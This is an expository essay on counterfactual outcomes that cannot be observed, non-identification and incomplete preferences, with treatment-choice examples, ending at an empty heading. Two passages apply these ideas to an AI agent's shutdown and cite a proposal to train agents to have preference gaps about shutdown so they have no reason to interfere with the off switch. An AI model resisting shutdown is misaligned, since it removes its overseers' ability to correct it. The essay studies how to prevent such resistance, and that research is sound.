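# Unobservable Counterfactual Outcomes and Preference Gaps That Learning Cannot Close

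## Outcomes an agent never sees and preferences it cannot settle

A patient with a serious disease has to choose one of two treatments. The standard treatment will give her nine and a half more years. The new treatment will give her sixteen years if her disease is of a kind that responds to it, and four years if it is not. She will find out how the treatment she takes turns out, but not how the other would have turned out for her, and she will not see what happens to her family after her death.

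Two bodies of theory deal with her position. Statisticians study what anyone can learn about results that nobody observed. Decision theorists study agents (anything that chooses actions and receives information, such as a person, firm or machine) that neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equal. Both subjects bear on whether more evidence will always eventually let an agent rank two options that it cannot rank now because it knows too little about what they would lead to.

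### Potential outcomes and what hides them

The potential outcome of an action for a given case is the result the action would have in that case, whether or not anyone takes it. The patient has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment. Once she has chosen one treatment, the potential outcome of the other is a counterfactual outcome.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines a causal effect in notation that builds on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. For a unit $u$ (a patient, a pupil, a room), $Y_t(u)$ is the response if $u$ gets treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ is the response if $u$ gets the alternative $c$. The effect of $t$ on $u$, relative to $c$, is the difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Nobody can observe more than one of these potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

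The problem looks worse in some situations than in others. In Holland's mild example, someone flicks a light switch to see what it does and feels that they know both outcomes. In his hard example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and nobody will ever see the score the same child would have got after a year on the old one.

The light switch stands for actions that the agent has not yet tried but can try later. The agent can learn what such an action would have done by trying it, given two assumptions. The response must not depend on when the action takes place, which Holland calls temporal stability. And the earlier action must not change the unit enough to affect the later response, which he calls causal transience. Flicking the switch at noon shows what it would have done at eleven only under these assumptions, which would be unreasonable if the light had been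 flickering by itself all morning.

The second assumption does not hold for the fourth-grader or the patient. A year of arithmetic changes the child, and a course of treatment changes the patient, so a second attempt would be on a different case. Acting differently only changes which of the two outcomes stays hidden. A researcher can assume that a second patient is alike in every way that matters and use her outcome in place of the missing one, or can give up on the individual and estimate an average over many patients. Holland acknowledges that both approaches rest on assumptions that no data can test, and that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about.

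Events after an observer stops observing are hidden for another reason. An artificial agent stops observing at shutdown, after which it takes no actions and receives no percepts (the inputs it gets from its environment at each step) unless somebody restarts it. A post-shutdown outcome is a state of the world after that point. Other people can see such outcomes, and a restarted agent could hear about them, but the agent cannot observe them itself. If it stays on to watch, it sees the outcome of a different action. An agent choosing between shutting down and carrying on therefore won't see what its own shutdown leads to, whichever it chooses. If it carries on, the outcome of shutting down is counterfactual and nobody sees it. That outcome occurs only if the agent shuts down, and then the agent can't see it.

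### Preference gaps and the small-improvement test

If the patient thinks it over and prefers neither treatment, she may be indifferent. *The Shutdown Problem*, an essay about artificial agents and their off switches, illustrates indifference with two similar envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Adding a bill to either envelope breaks the tie. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Someone may prefer neither career, and may still prefer neither if the legal career is made slightly better.

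That difference gives a test for preference gaps. If an agent prefers neither of two options, A and B, we can improve A slightly to A+, so that the agent prefers A+ to A. An agent that was indifferent between A and B should now prefer A+ to B. If it still prefers neither, it has a preference gap. But preferring A+ to B doesn't prove that the agent was indifferent, because the improvement may have been big enough to settle the choice despite a gap. Versions of this argument about preferences go back to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published one and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

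Philosophers dispute what examples like Raz's show. John Broome and others argue that it is indeterminate which career is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang, who named the small-improvement argument, thinks that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. Both claims are about the value of the options, and an agent can fail to rank the options whichever claim is right. Another objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that one career may be better and the chooser does not know which. This objection matters more for the effect of evidence because, if it is right, some gaps that seem to come from a person's values come from ignorance, and learning might close them.

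### Many probabilities or many utilities

Decision theorists model the two sources of a preference gap separately. A gap is belief-based when it arises because the agent's probabilities are imprecise, and taste-based when the agent's values do not rank the options even with all probabilities known.

The standard model of belief-based gaps comes from Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986. Bewley started from the usual axioms of expected utility and dropped completeness, the requirement that the agent can compare any two options. The agent then has one utility function $u$ and a belief set $\Pi$, the set of probability distributions that it treats as admissible. It prefers $f$ to $g$ when $f$ has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set:

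$$f \succ g \iff E_\pi[u(f)] > E_\pi[u(g)] \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Suppose the patient values each year of life equally and puts the probability that her disease is responsive anywhere between one third and two thirds. At probability $p$ the new treatment is worth $4 + 12p$ years, which ranges from 8 to 12. The standard treatment is worth 9.5 years, so it is better at some probabilities in her range and worse at others, and she has no preference. Adding three months to the standard treatment brings it to 9.75 years, which still leaves her without a preference, so this is a gap by the small-improvement test. She would prefer the standard treatment only if it improved by more than two and a half years.

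The counterpart rule goes back to Robert Aumann's work of 1962. Here the agent has one probability distribution $\pi$ and a set $U$ of utility functions, and prefers $f$ to $g$ when every utility function agrees:

$$f \succ g \iff E_\pi[u(f)] > E_\pi[u(g)] \ \text{ for all } u \in U.$$

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls this the single-prior expected multi-utility model. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) writes out both rules for gambles on a two-state event, with a weak inequality instead of the strict one.

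Suppose the probability that the same patient's disease is responsive is exactly one half, but she is unsure how much risk she is willing to take with her remaining years. One utility function counts years as they are, $u_1(x) = x$, and another is more cautious, $u_2(x) = \sqrt{x}$. Under $u_1$, the new treatment has an expected utility of 10, compared with 9.5 for the standard treatment. Under $u_2$, the new treatment has an expected utility of $(4 + 2)/2 = 3$, compared with about 3.08 for the standard treatment. The two functions rank the treatments in opposite orders, and would still do so if the standard treatment gave her three more months of life. Her choices between these two treatments could look the same as before, even though she is now unsure about her preferences and not about the probability.

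In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) use a rule that allows a set of probabilities and a set of utilities at once, and ranks two options only when every pairing of a probability with a utility agrees. They measure incompleteness of belief about an event by the width of its range of probabilities, which is one third here. They measure incompleteness of taste about a gamble by the width of the range of sure amounts that the agent cannot rank against it. When the probability is known to be one half, the patient cannot rank the new treatment against any sure lifespan between 9 and 10 years, so her incompleteness of taste is one year. If she has both the vague probabilities and the vague attitude to risk, the range runs from about 7.1 years to 12.

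An imprecise belief set creates a preference gap only when combined with a rule that requires every distribution in the set to agree. Under the rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler characterised, the agent instead values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. The patient with the vague probabilities would then value the new treatment at 8 and prefer the standard one, and would have no preference gaps. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare Bewley's rule with its opposite, which ranks one option as at least as good as another if at least one distribution in the set supports that ranking. This opposite rule can compare any two options, but its rankings are not always transitive. For example, the patient would rate the new treatment as equal to both 9.5 and 9.75 sure years, while preferring 9.75 to 9.5.

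A well-known objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent with gaps can lose by trading. The patient might trade a place on the improved standard treatment for one on the new treatment, since she prefers neither, then trade that for the unimproved standard treatment and end up three months worse off. Bewley answers by assuming inertia, which means that the agent leaves its status quo only for something it prefers, so the first trade never happens. He grants that rationality does not require inertia and claims only that the two are consistent.

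### What evidence does to a belief set

An agent with a single distribution learns by conditioning that distribution on what the agent observes. An agent with a belief set can condition each distribution in the set and keep all the results. In Bewley's theorem, the agent prefers $f$ to $g$ given an event $B$ exactly when the expected utility of $f$ conditional on $B$ is higher under every distribution in the original set. Every distribution in that set gives positive probability to every possible event, so the conditioning is always defined. This procedure does not discard distributions that predicted badly.

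Suppose a test comes out positive for 80 per cent of responsive cases and 20 per cent of the rest. Either result would close the gap. A positive result multiplies the odds of a responsive disease by four, which raises the patient's lowest probability from one third to two thirds and her highest from two thirds to eight ninths. The new treatment is then worth between 12 and about 14.7 years, and it is better than the standard one under every distribution. After a negative result, the probabilities range from one ninth to one third. The new treatment is then worth at most 8 years, and the standard one is better under every distribution.

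The ratio between her highest and lowest odds, however, is four both before and after the test. Her probabilities move closer together only because the evidence pushes both ends towards the same extreme. Conflicting evidence does not have this effect. If an independent positive result follows a negative one, the range widens again, back to where it started.

We would therefore expect evidence to shrink a belief set and so close belief-based gaps, but to leave taste-based gaps unchanged. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies. Information may help her if she is unsure how likely she is to fall ill, but not if she is unsure how much risk she can tolerate. Their experiment suggests that tastes are the main source of people's gaps, while Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports choices that fit Bewley's rule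 but not models that assume completeness.

The expectation about tastes needs a qualification, because evidence can close a taste-based gap about risk by removing the risk. Telling the patient that the probability is exactly one half leaves her torn between $u_1$ and $u_2$, but telling her which kind of disease she has settles her choice, because no risk remains and both utility functions rank sixteen years above nine and a half. Evidence cannot do this for another choice that Karni and Vierø describe, between 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality and 15 years at 90 per cent, because the chooser already knows what each treatment brings.

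Unseen outcomes are a problem for the half about beliefs. The test moved the patient's belief set because a positive result was more probable in one state than in the other. Suppose she instead skips the test, takes the standard treatment and lives her nine and a half years. That experience was equally probable whether or not her disease would have responded to the new drug, so conditioning on it leaves every distribution unchanged, and the range is still one third to two thirds. A thousand more patients on the standard treatment would not move it either. Statisticians call this non-identification, meaning that even complete knowledge of everything observable leaves several answers open. Inertia makes the problem worse, because a patient with a gap stays on the standard treatment, and that treatment's results cannot close the gap. Even the test depends on somebody having acted differently,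 since its figures of 80 and 20 per cent have to come from earlier patients who took the new drug. Those figures help her only if she is like those patients in the relevant ways.

A doctor with many similar patients can learn about the new drug by giving it to some of them, but a single patient cannot make that comparison on herself, and an agent has even less evidence about what follows its own shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training artificial agents to have preference gaps between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to interfere with the off switch. If such a gap came from the agent's ignorance of what happens after shutdown, relying on it would be safe only as long as no evidence could narrow the agent's belief set enough to close it.

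## Why data cannot revise some beliefs

More evidence of the kind an agent already has will close some belief-based gaps but never others. The reason is the difference between sampling uncertainty and non-identification, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished in 1949. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2024) begins with this distinction. An investigator with a small sample is unsure what the whole population looks like, and that uncertainty shrinks as observations come in. Non-identification is a separate problem that more data of the same kind cannot solve. Solving it requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

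### The people who never got the treatment

Suppose a health register covers a whole population. Sixty per cent of the people in it received treatment B, which succeeded for 70 per cent of them. The other 40 per cent received something else, so nobody saw what B would have done for them. A planner wants to know how often B would succeed if everybody got it. If $r$ is the rate at which B would have succeeded among the people who did not get it, the answer is

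$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times r = 0.42 + 0.4r.$$

Since $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1, B's success rate lies somewhere between 0.42 and 0.82, and that interval is its identified set.

The register does not determine whether $r$ is also 0.7. Doctors may have given B to the patients it suited, which would make $r$ lower, or they may have kept it for patients whom nothing else had helped, in which case $r$ could be lower or higher.

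*Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* (Manski, 1999) gives the general form of this bound. If outcomes lie between a lowest value $K_0$ and a highest value $K_1$, the data determine the average outcome among people who got the treatment, but the average that everyone else would have had with it could be anywhere from $K_0$ to $K_1$. The width of the bound is $K_1 - K_0$ multiplied by the share of people who did not get the treatment. Here the width is 0.40 at any sample size. A register of a million people estimates the 60 and 70 per cent more precisely than a register of a hundred, but it provides no more information about $r$. If the outcome has no upper limit, as with income, there is no upper bound.

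### The proof

Let $\phi$ stand for everything that the distribution of the data depends on. In the example, it is the share of people who got B together with B's success rate among them. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever else matters to the decision, which here is $r$. Before seeing any data the agent has a probability distribution over both, its prior. We can split it into an opinion about $\phi$ and an opinion about $\theta$ for each value of $\phi$:

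$$\pi(\theta, \phi) = \pi(\theta \mid \phi)\,\pi(\phi).$$

Once $\phi$ is fixed, the data $y$ are equally probable whatever $\theta$ is, so $p(y \mid \theta, \phi) = p(y \mid \phi)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi(\theta \mid \phi, y) = \frac{p(y \mid \phi)\,\pi(\theta \mid \phi)}{\int p(y \mid \phi)\,\pi(\theta' \mid \phi)\,d\theta'}$$

$$= \frac{p(y \mid \phi)\,\pi(\theta \mid \phi)}{p(y \mid \phi)} = \pi(\theta \mid \phi).$$

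The factor $p(y \mid \phi)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining integrand integrates to one, and the factor cancels. For any given $\phi$, the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ are therefore the same before and after seeing the data, no matter what the data are or how much there is. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) calls $\pi(\phi)$ the revisable part of the prior and $\pi(\theta \mid \phi)$ the unrevisable part.

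Statisticians at first disagreed about whether identification concerned the prior, the posterior (the agent's distribution after the data) or the likelihood (the probability of the data as a function of the unknowns), according to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, a history of the debate. In the 1970s, Joseph Kadane answered that identification is a property of the likelihood function, in a passage quoted by San Martin and Gonzalez (2010). The proof supports this, because the cancellation happens for every prior, as a result of $p(y \mid \phi)$ not containing $\theta$. No choice of prior on $r$ therefore makes $r$ easier to learn about from the register.

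The agent's overall opinion of $\theta$ can still change, because it averages the conditional opinions over what the agent now believes about $\phi$:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) = \int \pi(\theta \mid \phi)\,\pi(\phi \mid y)\,d\phi.$$

Suppose an agent believes that doctors gave B to the patients it suited best. It concludes that $r$ cannot exceed $q$, the success rate among people who got B, and treats every value of $r$ between 0 and $q$ as equally likely. If it also initially treats every value of $q$ as equally likely, its expectation of $r$ is 0.25. A large register then shows that $q$ is 0.7, and the expectation rises to 0.35. The data have changed the agent's beliefs about people whom nobody saw taking B. But the agent still treats every value of the ratio $r/q$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, just as it did before seeing the data.

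Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as a drawback of doing without identification. An agent with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) can always carry out the analysis, but some quantities, like that ratio, will have identical priors and posteriors. So we cannot tell whether data identify a quantity by checking whether the agent's opinion of it has moved. Giacomini and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to alter the prior and see how much the posterior changes. For $q$, the effect of a reasonable change in the prior fades as the register grows, but for $r$ some of the effect remains at any sample size.

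### From one prior to a set of priors

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, worked out what the posterior looks like in large samples. If the agent treats all values of $r$ as equally likely, whatever $\phi$ may be, then with unlimited data it will treat all values of B's success rate between 0.42 and 0.82 as equally likely. Its central 90 per cent credible interval is then 0.44 to 0.80, which excludes part of the range that the data allow. A statistician who uses no prior, and wants a procedure that is right nine times in ten whatever the true rate is, has no grounds for excluding 0.43. The two methods usually give almost the same interval in large samples when the quantity is identified. Here they still disagree, entirely because of the part of the agent's prior that data cannot revise.

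*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) removes the disagreement by not requiring that prior. The agent keeps a single prior for $\phi$, since the choice makes a negligible difference in large samples. It admits every distribution for $\theta$ given $\phi$ that stays within the identified set. It then updates each resulting prior separately, as in Bewley's model. The agent's expectations of B's success rate form an interval from the expected lower bound to the expected upper bound.

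Suppose the agent starts with a flat prior over three shares: people who got B and succeeded, people who got B and failed, and people who did not get B. Before any data, its expectations of B's success rate run from 0.333 to 0.667. Once the register holds a hundred people in the proportions of the example, they run from 0.417 to 0.816, and with ten thousand, from 0.420 to 0.820. The interval is wider than at the start because fewer people got B than the agent expected. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that such an interval converges to the true identified set, or to the smallest interval containing it if the set has holes.

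Bewley's agent doesn't discard priors that predicted the data badly, but doing so would make no difference. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) points out that all the priors in such a set have the same distribution for $\phi$, so they all gave the data the same probability and none can be discarded for predicting worse than the others.

### When a gap is permanent

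Take two options, $f$ and $g$, and let $\Delta(\theta, \phi)$ be the utility of $f$ minus the utility of $g$ when the unknowns have those values. For each distribution $\pi$ in the agent's belief set, write

$$D_\pi(\phi) = E_\pi[\Delta(\theta, \phi) \mid \phi]$$

for the expected difference once $\phi$ is known. Because data leave $\pi(\theta \mid \phi)$ alone, the expected difference after data $y$ is simply the average of $D_\pi(\phi)$ over what the agent now believes about $\phi$. As the data accumulate, those beliefs concentrate on the true value $\phi_0$, provided that the prior did not rule it out. If $D_\pi$ is bounded and has no jump at $\phi_0$, the average converges to $D_\pi(\phi_0)$. The gap is therefore permanent if

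$$\inf_{\pi \in \Pi} D_\pi(\phi_0) < 0 < \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D_\pi(\phi_0).$$

When this holds, at least one distribution in the belief set favours $f$ at the true $\phi$ and at least one favours $g$. After enough data, the first always favours $f$ and the second always favours $g$, so under Bewley's rule the agent never ranks the options.

The condition is easier to check with Giacomini and Kitagawa's set. For every value of $\theta$ in the identified set, it includes a distribution that puts probability one on that value, so the gap is permanent whenever $\Delta$ is positive at some values in the identified set and negative at others. Economists who study treatment choice start from the same situation. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026), the difficult case is one where the treatment's net benefit could be strictly positive or strictly negative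 even if the decision maker knew everything that the data identify. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) has a version in which the evidence consists of several estimated average effects, and knowing those averages exactly would still only confine the effect that matters to an interval.

Now suppose the planner is choosing between B and an older treatment, A. Everyone in the population used A for years, so its success rate is known. How B compares with A depends on that rate.

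| A's known success rate | B's rate minus A's, over the identified set | The planner's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | from +0.02 to +0.42 | prefers B |
| 0.50 | from −0.08 to +0.32 | preference gap |
| 0.90 | from −0.48 to −0.08 | prefers A |

The planner is equally ignorant of $r$ in all three rows. When A succeeds 40 per cent of the time, this ignorance does no harm, because B is better even if it would have failed everyone who did not get it. A quantity that no data can identify produces a gap only when the ranking of the options changes within the identified set. When A succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the ranking changes at $r = 0.2$.

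The middle row passes the small-improvement test for a gap, because the planner still has no preference when A's rate rises from 0.50 to 0.51, or even to 0.80. The planner prefers A under every distribution only when A's rate exceeds 0.82, an improvement of more than 0.32. A drop of more than 0.08 is enough to make the planner prefer B.

The comparison becomes less certain if the other 40 per cent received A and the register is the only source of information about either treatment. If A succeeded for half of the people who got it, its success rate for everybody lies between 0.20 and 0.80, and B's rate minus A's lies between −0.38 and 0.62. Without data, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the register halves the range. But Manski proves in the 1999 paper that a range of this kind always contains zero. With two treatments, the most lopsided register possible is one where B succeeded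 for everyone who got it and A failed everyone who got it, and even then the range begins at zero. With any less extreme register, the difference could be positive or negative.

### Assumptions and narrower belief sets

"Permanent" here means permanent for this kind of data. If an agent finds a way to observe some of the missing outcomes, that changes what $\phi$ contains, and the condition has to be checked again. Without new data, the planner can still close the gap by assuming something about $r$.

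Analysts usually assume that people who got B would, on average, respond to it as everyone else would. That sets $r$ at 0.7 and B's rate at 0.70, well above 0.50. The assumption is easy to defend if chance decided who got B, as in a properly run randomised experiment. But if doctors and patients decided, there is often little reason to believe it, and Manski notes that nobody can test it because the outcomes needed for a test are missing.

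Weaker assumptions sometimes suffice. Suppose the population lives in two districts of equal size. In the north, 30 per cent of people got B and it succeeded for 85 per cent of them. In the south, 90 per cent got it and it succeeded for 65 per cent of them. These figures add up to the same overall register as before. If everyone got B, its success rate could be anywhere from 0.255 to 0.955 in the north and from 0.585 to 0.685 in the south. If the planner assumes only that this rate is the same in both districts, it must lie in both intervals. It is therefore at least 0.585, so B beats A at 0.50. Economists call the district an instrumental variable. Manski knows of no general way to tell in advance whether such an assumption will be strong enough, so the planner has to work out the bounds case by case.

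*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives a medical example of this approach. Drug trials usually compare only a few doses. If raising a patient's dose never makes the drug less effective and never prevents a side effect that a lower dose would have caused, the results at the tested doses put bounds on the results at untested doses. Manski thinks this assumption is often credible, though it can fail when the disease and the side effects interact. In general, stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

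The agent can also start with a narrower belief set. Suppose it is inclined to treat all values of $r$ as equally likely but does not fully trust that judgement. It can admit every mixture that puts weight $1 - \varepsilon$ on this benchmark and weight $\varepsilon$ on any other distribution. Its lowest expectation of $r$ is then $0.5(1 - \varepsilon)$, and its lowest expectation of B's success rate is $0.62 - 0.2\varepsilon$. With A at 0.50, the agent prefers B if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.6 and has a permanent gap if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.6. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig instead admit every distribution within a chosen distance of the benchmark. They argue that researchers usually know too much to admit every distribution and too little to defend a single one. This seems true of researchers, but the register cannot help the agent choose between an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and 0.7, so that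 choice is as unrevisable as a single prior would be.

Some ways of narrowing the set also make an agent that judges options by their worst case value a policy differently depending on whether it looks for the worst case before or after seeing the data. In an example from Lim (2026), *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, a policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population lies within 1 of that figure. The agent narrows its belief set by requiring the expected effect in the target population to be zero. Approving the policy regardless of the study's result is then worth exactly zero under every prior in the set. If the study reveals the effect in its own population perfectly, and the agent waits for the result before looking for the worst case, the worst case is −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one, which averages to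 −1. No prior in the set combines those two figures, because every prior in it must give an average of zero. Lim proves that this mismatch is absent exactly when the belief set allows a separate range of distributions for each value of $\phi$ and lets them combine freely. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set has this form, and so does the belief set with the weight $\varepsilon$ if the agent applies it separately at each value of $\phi$.

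### Choosing without a ranking

A planner with a permanent gap still has to treat people. Manski regards this as a problem of choice under ambiguity, a term he took from Daniel Ellsberg's work on gambles with unknown odds. The planner knows which options are available but knows only a set of possibilities for how good they are. An option is dominated if some other option is never worse and sometimes better, and Manski advised in 1999 against choosing such an option. If two undominated options are equally good in every possible case, the planner is indifferent between them. Otherwise, each is better than the other in some possible case and the planner cannot order them, so the question of how to choose "has no unambiguously correct answer".

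Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and with A at 0.50 the rules lead to different choices. A planner who follows the maximin rule compares the lowest success rate each treatment could have, 0.50 for A and 0.42 for B, and gives everyone A. A planner with a single prior that treats all values of $r$ as equally likely expects B to succeed 62 per cent of the time, and gives everyone B. A planner who just assumes $r$ is 0.7 also gives everyone B.

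Manski objects that a planner who uses any of these rules replaces the problem it has with one it can solve. The maximin rule is clearly justified in a game against an opponent who wants the planner to do badly, but $r$ isn't an opponent. Using a prior is consistent with well-known axioms of rational choice, but Manski stresses that satisfying the axioms does not ensure good results if the prior is bad. In his view, the planner may still use any of these rules, but cannot claim on the evidence that the resulting choice is the best one.

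In the 2025 paper, he himself prefers minimax regret. The regret of a decision is how far it falls short of the best decision the planner could have made knowing the truth, and the planner picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. Giving everyone A risks a regret of 0.32, if B's true rate is 0.82. Giving everyone B risks 0.08, if its true rate is 0.42. The planner can reduce the largest regret to 0.064 by giving B to 80 per cent of the population and A to 20 per cent, which produces the same regret at either extreme of B's possible rates.

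Manski likes this criterion because the chosen policy is never far from the best one. That makes the rule attractive but does not show that the split is optimal, and his 1999 complaint seems to apply here too. The split has another advantage if the planner assigns treatments by lot, because it then creates a randomised experiment. If later patients resemble earlier ones, the results can close the gap for them, whereas a maximin planner who gives everyone A learns nothing more about B.

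### The agent with only one prior

A critic may object that all of this depends on letting the agent have a set of priors. An agent with one prior has a definite expectation of $r$, and therefore of B's success rate, so it either ranks the two treatments or is indifferent between them. It has no belief-based gap, however little the data identify. Many Bayesian statisticians have seen no difficulty here. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, traces their attitude to a remark by Dennis Lindley in 1971 and criticises a more recent defence of it. Lynn Eberly and Bradley Carlin, whom San Martin and Gonzalez quote, argue that a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior, so in some sense identifiability is "a non-issue".

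The critic is right that an agent with a single prior has no gap, but its ranking can still depend on a belief that this kind of evidence cannot test. Suppose two agents have one prior each. The first treats all values of $r$ as equally likely and expects B to succeed 62 per cent of the time. The second thinks that doctors mostly withheld B from people it would not have helped, so it expects $r$ to be 0.1 and B to succeed 46 per cent of the time. With A at 50 per cent, the first agent chooses B and the second chooses A. A large enough register would resolve a disagreement about B's success rate among the people who got it, provided neither agent had ruled out the truth in advance. But the register contains no evidence about $r$, so the agents can share every record it will ever contain and still disagree about $r$ as much as they did at the start.

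Choosing a neutral prior does not solve the problem, because there is more than one way to be neutral. Suppose a thousand people did not get B. An agent that treats all values of $r$ as equally likely gives a 20 per cent chance that B is worse than A. Another agent treats every possible pattern of successes and failures among the thousand as equally likely, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each person. This agent will be almost certain that $r$ is close to 0.5 and that B is better. Both agents could claim to have assumed nothing, and the data in the register do not favour either prior.

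The best defence of a single prior is that it can rest on evidence from other sources. For example, data on wages and employment cannot fully separate the supply of labour from the demand for it. When wages and employment tend to rise together, the data only confine the responsiveness of supply to an interval, whose ends depend on how much the two vary. Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton therefore based their prior on studies of individual workers and firms, and gave 90 per cent probability to values between 0.1 and 2.2. This is much better than guessing, but Giacomini and colleagues, who discuss the example, observe that such studies may not justify confidence in the prior's particular shape. If the agent's choice between two policies changes with that shape, the studies have not settled the choice, and more data on wages and employment will not do so either.

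## What randomised experiments leave open

The health register left $r$ unknown because doctors and patients had decided who got treatment B. A randomised trial removes that problem by letting chance decide. The people who get the treatment then differ from everybody else only by luck, so their success rate estimates the rate the whole population would have with the treatment. The success rate among the people who go without it likewise estimates the population's rate without the treatment. A large enough trial therefore shows how common each potential outcome is in the population.

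A randomised experiment does not reveal how each person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it. In a very large trial, 50 per cent of untreated people and 60 per cent of treated people might recover. The treatment may cause one person in ten to recover and make no difference to anyone else, or it may cause five in ten to recover and prevent four others from recovering. The trial cannot distinguish these cases because both produce the same two rates and it records only one outcome for each person.

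### How much harm the results allow

Here, a treatment harms someone if they would recover only without it, and helps someone if they would recover only with it. Let $h$ be the share of people whom the treatment harms. The trial fixes the totals in the table below, so $h$ determines the other three shares.

| | Recovers without treatment | Does not recover without treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
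| Recovers with treatment | $0.5 - h$ | $0.1 + h$ | 0.6 |
| Does not recover with treatment | $h$ | $0.4 - h$ | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so $h$ lies between 0 and 0.4. The share of people the treatment helps is always 0.1 higher than $h$, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Every $h$ from 0 to 0.4 gives a table that fits the trial perfectly, so no analysis of these two rates can narrow that range.

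The same reasoning works for any two recovery rates, $p_0$ without treatment and $p_1$ with it. Everyone whom the treatment harms belongs both to the people who would recover without it and to the people who would not recover with it, so $h$ cannot exceed the smaller of those groups. And the share harmed minus the share helped always equals $p_0 - p_1$, so $h$ cannot be less than that difference. Together these give the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding:

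$$\max\{0,\; p_0 - p_1\} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1 - p_1\}.$$

The two ends meet only if one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1, so that everybody in one arm of the trial has the same outcome. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

### When the unknown share matters

An agent choosing whether to treat everyone may not need to know $h$. If a harm counts $\lambda$ times as much as a benefit, the net value of treating everyone is

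$$(0.1 + h) - \lambda h = 0.1 - (\lambda - 1)h.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the unknown share $h$ drops out and treatment is worth 0.1. When $\lambda$ is 2, treatment is worth between −0.3 and 0.1, depending on $h$. The worst case is $h = 0.4$, where treatment still has positive value as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.25. Above 1.25, the net value is positive at one end of the identified set and negative at the other, so an agent that admits the whole range has a permanent preference gap.

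Two agents with different values of $\lambda$ can therefore share the same data and be equally ignorant of $h$, yet only one has a gap. An agent with $\lambda = 1$ cares how many people recover, which depends on the two rates separately. An agent with $\lambda = 2$ has what statisticians call an asymmetric utility, meaning that it values a person's recovery or death partly by comparison with what would otherwise have happened to that person. It therefore needs to know about pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. Its gap is still belief-based, since it would rank the options if it knew $h$, but the gap exists only because its utility function depends on something the trial cannot measure.

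### Dividing people into groups

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the tightest possible bounds for trials that also record covariates, which are characteristics such as age that people have before treatment. His method applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds separately to people with the same covariates $X$, then averages the results:

$$E\big[\max\{0,\; p_0(X) - p_1(X)\}\big] \;\le\; h \;\le\; E\big[\min\{p_0(X),\; 1 - p_1(X)\}\big].$$

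Suppose half the people in the trial have a severe form of the disease, and treatment raises their recovery rate from 20 to 50 per cent. The other half have a mild form, and treatment lowers their rate from 80 to 70 per cent. The overall rates are still 50 and 60 per cent, but the treatment harms between 0 and 20 per cent of the severe cases and between 10 and 30 per cent of the mild ones, so $h$ is now between 0.05 and 0.25. Treating everyone is better than treating nobody at every possible $h$ if $\lambda$ is below 1.4, and worse at every possible $h$ if $\lambda$ is above 3. The gap remains only when $\lambda$ is between 1.4 and 3. A doctor who can tell the cases apart can also raise the overall recovery rate to 65 per cent by treating only the severe ones.

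Kallus tried the method on a French experiment in which unemployed people got standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well have approved it. The lower bound on the share of people harmed was zero without covariates but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. The same happened for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The covariates predicted employment rather weakly and did not narrow the bounds by much, but they were enough to show that each change would have left some people worse off. In a simulation where Kallus made the covariates increasingly informative, the range shrank from 0–0.5 to a single value, 0.25.

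The lower bound in this method is the average loss in the groups that do worse under the new treatment, multiplied by those groups' share of the population. The method can therefore prove harm only when the average effect in some group is negative. Kallus adds that it remains impossible to say which individuals the treatment harms.

### Adding data on what people choose

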